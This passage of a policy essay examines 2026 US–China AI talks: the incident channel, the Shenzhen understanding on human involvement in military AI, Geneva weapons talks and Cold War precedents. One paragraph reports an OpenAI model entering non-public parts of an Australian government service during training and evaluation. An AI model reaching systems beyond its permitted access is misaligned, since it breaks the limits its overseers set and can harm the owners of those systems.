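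| What the dialogue is for | Bessent: testing models before release and "keeping human judgment firmly in command" | "Risks and benefits related to AI" | The American agenda is more specific |
| Military decisions, November | Bessent: no "major military operation" without a human | Xi: ensure that AI "always remains under human control" | Only the American version mentions the military |

The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese list kept "AI", and Xinhua used "AI" again when it reported Xi's words in November. The name itself matters little, but the discrepancy is a reason to be careful about relying on either government's account of what they agreed about weapons.

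The September deal also included faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Those communications could matter as much as the AI channel, because an officer who sees an unexplained attack may not know whether AI was involved.

### What counts as an incident?

The channel is meant to let either government warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. Some have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough and what each side would have to disclose. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still left these questions open,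 along with who would staff the channel and what a government should do after receiving an alert.

A case from June 2026 shows why the threshold is hard to set. During internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that individual records had been accessed. If the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry, a quick American alert could have stopped Beijing from treating the intrusion as espionage. But it would also have revealed to Beijing what the model could do and perhaps how it got in, so some American officials would have wanted to keep quiet.

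Chinese officials would also have had to decide whether to believe the alert. A government whose spies are caught breaking into a network has a motive to blame a runaway model. An alert is therefore more convincing if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything, or if it includes details that help the victim repair the damage. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hinder even that.

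### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on military AI, and he counted this among the trip's main achievements. "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions," he said, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

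The Chinese account of the meeting does not confirm this. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the countries should communicate more about AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The article does not mention weapons or armed forces in connection with AI, and it presents human control as something Xi called for, not as an agreement between the two men.

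The agreement Bessent described may still be real. Official accounts of such meetings are selective, and the Chinese one included Trump's remark that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence", which Beijing wanted on record. Xi also had little reason to object, since Chinese diplomats have asked for human control of weapons for years. But because only the American side has described the agreement, Beijing could easily disown it. If the PLA fields a weapon that seems to break it, Beijing can say that Xi was only repeating a general principle.

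It is also unclear whether the two governments have held a meeting of the new dialogue. Both had promised another exchange in or by November, but as of November 17 they had not announced a separate date for one. Bessent had said a week earlier that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so the leaders' conversation there may have been the exchange. If so, it was probably too short to compare methods of testing models, which Bessent had put on the agenda. Shi and Liu (2026), in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, report that he said the countries were still "establishing" the dialogue, which the White House had called established in September. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

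### Any military decision, or only major ones?

In the same interview, Bessent described the agreement in three ways that would forbid quite different things. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that no "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

Read strictly, the first version would allow the Navy's Phalanx gun to fire in automatic mode only if switching it on counts as human involvement. The last version forbids almost nothing, because leaders order large operations themselves. Trump ordered the campaign against Iran, so it would have complied even if nobody had checked any of the targets AI proposed. The strike on the school in Minab would probably have complied with all three versions, if David Petraeus is right that a person made the final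 decision.

The middle version depends on the word "major", which Bessent did not define. Defining it by target would work better than counting weapons, because a single drone that sank a Chinese destroyer could start a war, while a thousand interceptors fired at incoming drones would be purely defensive. The rule could require a person's approval for any attack on a crewed ship, the other country's territory or its nuclear forces, and exempt defences against missiles and drones.

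The current understanding does not clearly forbid anything that either military is known to do, so officials in either country cannot easily object that it helps the other. Bessent made the same point, saying that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", though in the same interview he argued that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He accepts at least one limit while believing that the United States must stay ahead, which is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the guardrails argument.

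### Which side refuses rules?

In Shenzhen Trump also warned that regulating AI could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). In September he had agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the United States also asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI.

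These positions are compatible with what Bessent announced. The regulation Trump opposes would let other governments influence what American companies build. The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent describes it, creates no institution and leaves each government to judge its own compliance, which makes it acceptable to Trump but also weak as a limit.

China asks for more rules than the United States does. In September its foreign ministry called for a fair system of global AI governance with the United Nations at the centre. In October Foreign Minister Wang Yi wanted the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). China keeps proposing limits on AI and Washington keeps turning them down, which is evidence against the claim that China rejects all limits.

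One explanation is that China risks little by proposing rules the United States is sure to refuse. It can appear responsible without changing anything, and its proposed ban on autonomous weapons is so narrow that it would barely affect the PLA. Beijing also has economic interests at stake. Its diplomats argue that safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers, and the United States tightened its restrictions on AI chips again three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Rules written at the United Nations would give China some influence it now lacks over American companies.

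The best recent test of what both countries will accept was in Geneva, where governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years. On 21 November, two days after Trump and Xi met, the governments agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft them. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that they left open whether the rules will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so either Washington or Beijing could have blocked the decision, but neither did. Both have therefore accepted talks about limits, but not yet any new limit that others could enforce.

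### Confidence-building instead of arms control

Lonergan calls the September steps confidence-building measures and argues that people should not judge them as arms control. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps, such as a hotline or advance notice of an exercise, that help rivals understand each other's actions. Their purpose is to prevent a war that neither side wants. The dialogue and the channel do not slow either country's work on AI or change the balance of power between them, and they include no way to verify or enforce anything.

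In Lonergan's account, both governments face the same trade-off, because they see AI as central to their rivalry but fear what it could do in a nuclear crisis. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". China's 2021 position paper listed "strategic miscalculation" and the escalation of conflicts among the dangers of military AI. The Communist Party also sees AI as a possible threat to its own rule, a worry Washington doesn't share.

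Measures of this kind avoid most of the argument over guardrails. A phone line doesn't restrict anyone's weapons, so it matters little whether the rival accepts limits on its own weapons. A government gives up information instead, and it can decide how much to share in each case.

The label fits the incident channel better than it fits the Shenzhen understanding, which Bessent announced two weeks after Lonergan's article appeared. A promise that people will stay involved in military decisions is a limit, at least on paper, but it would do little to prevent a misreading. A Chinese officer watching an American swarm approach could not tell from the promise whether a person had ordered the attack, but could learn through the channel that the swarm had malfunctioned.

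### What American and Chinese experts proposed

The most detailed ideas for filling in these agreements come from the unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University. Two participants published proposals in September, shortly before Xi's visit. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack could not easily tell whether the other government had ordered the attack. If the target was nuclear command, its leaders might have only minutes to decide what had happened.

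This proposal specifies its targets, so it is much clearer than a rule about major actions. States would also give up little by accepting it. A state rarely needs to break into a rival's nuclear command system faster than a person can approve it, and doing so by accident could provoke the attack it fears most. But spies also enter these networks, and an intruder who is only reading files can look much like one who is preparing to shut the system down.

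Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wanted explicit bans on letting AI decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and protection for energy, finance and health care. Jiang also called for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise the two countries could use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. The word "involved" in the Shenzhen understanding already has this problem. A Pentagon official could take it to mean that a commander chose the area and the time limit, while Chinese diplomats have said that a weapon is acceptable only if people can suspend it at any moment.

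Jiang's last proposal was a military hotline for AI incidents. Jiang had in mind a case where one country's defensive AI responds automatically to something suspicious on its network, and the other country takes the response for an attack and retaliates. The first country's government could call to explain that the action was an accident, that nobody had authorised it, or that it was still finding out what had happened.

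Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that such lines work with China. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Chinese officials refused to take calls from their American counterparts. Freeman says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer", and automated cyber exchanges could be over by then.

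Freeman's objection weakens the case for some uses of a hotline more than others. Washington can explain an American system's malfunction even if nobody in Beijing is allowed to reply. But if a Chinese system malfunctions, a Chinese officer has to contact Washington first, which Freeman thinks the officer will not dare to do. The two governments could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance on a list of incidents that duty officers must report at once, so that Chinese leaders would have made the decision before the crisis. The governments would first have to agree on what counts as an incident, which they have not done, at least in public.

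### Do such statements cost anything?

Sceptics can say that all of this is talk. A promise to keep humans involved in major operations is poor evidence of peaceful aims under Andrew Kydd's model, because it does not restrict a hostile government. Such a government might even gain from making the promise if the other side relaxed.

The usual reply is that the United States and the Soviet Union began with equally modest steps. In 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis, they set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. The agreement limited no weapons. In 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS *Liberty* during a war with Arab states, Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading toward the scene were only going to investigate. In 1971 the two governments promised to notify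 each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon.

Some measures later developed into real limits. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states, including both superpowers, agreed to give 21 days' notice of major military manoeuvres in Europe, but not to allow inspections. In 1986 they lowered the threshold for notice and gave one another the right to inspect exercises on the ground. No state could refuse an inspection. A treaty capping tanks and aircraft in Europe followed in 1990.

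That history supports patience, but it took 11 years to get from giving notice of manoeuvres to allowing inspections, and it needed a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who was willing to let foreigners in. The early measures were also more precise than the ones on AI. The Helsinki states defined a major manoeuvre as one with more than 25,000 troops, so everyone knew when notice was due. The 1971 agreement specified the kind of accident that required a message. Bessent's "major military actions" and the "incidents" of September have no such definitions.

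The reply is stronger for the incident channel than for the promise of human involvement. Even hostile governments want to avoid a war by mistake, so the channel can be useful even if it proves nothing about their intentions, as long as someone answers it. The promise is useful only if it influences what armies do, and so far there is no sign that it has.

Both governments could make the Shenzhen understanding more credible without giving up any weapons, because its current wording restricts so little. Beijing could publish it in Chinese. The Pentagon could write it into the revision of Directive 3000.09 that Trump ordered in June, and the Central Military Commission could issue a matching regulation. If either government declined, the other would have good reason to doubt its promise.
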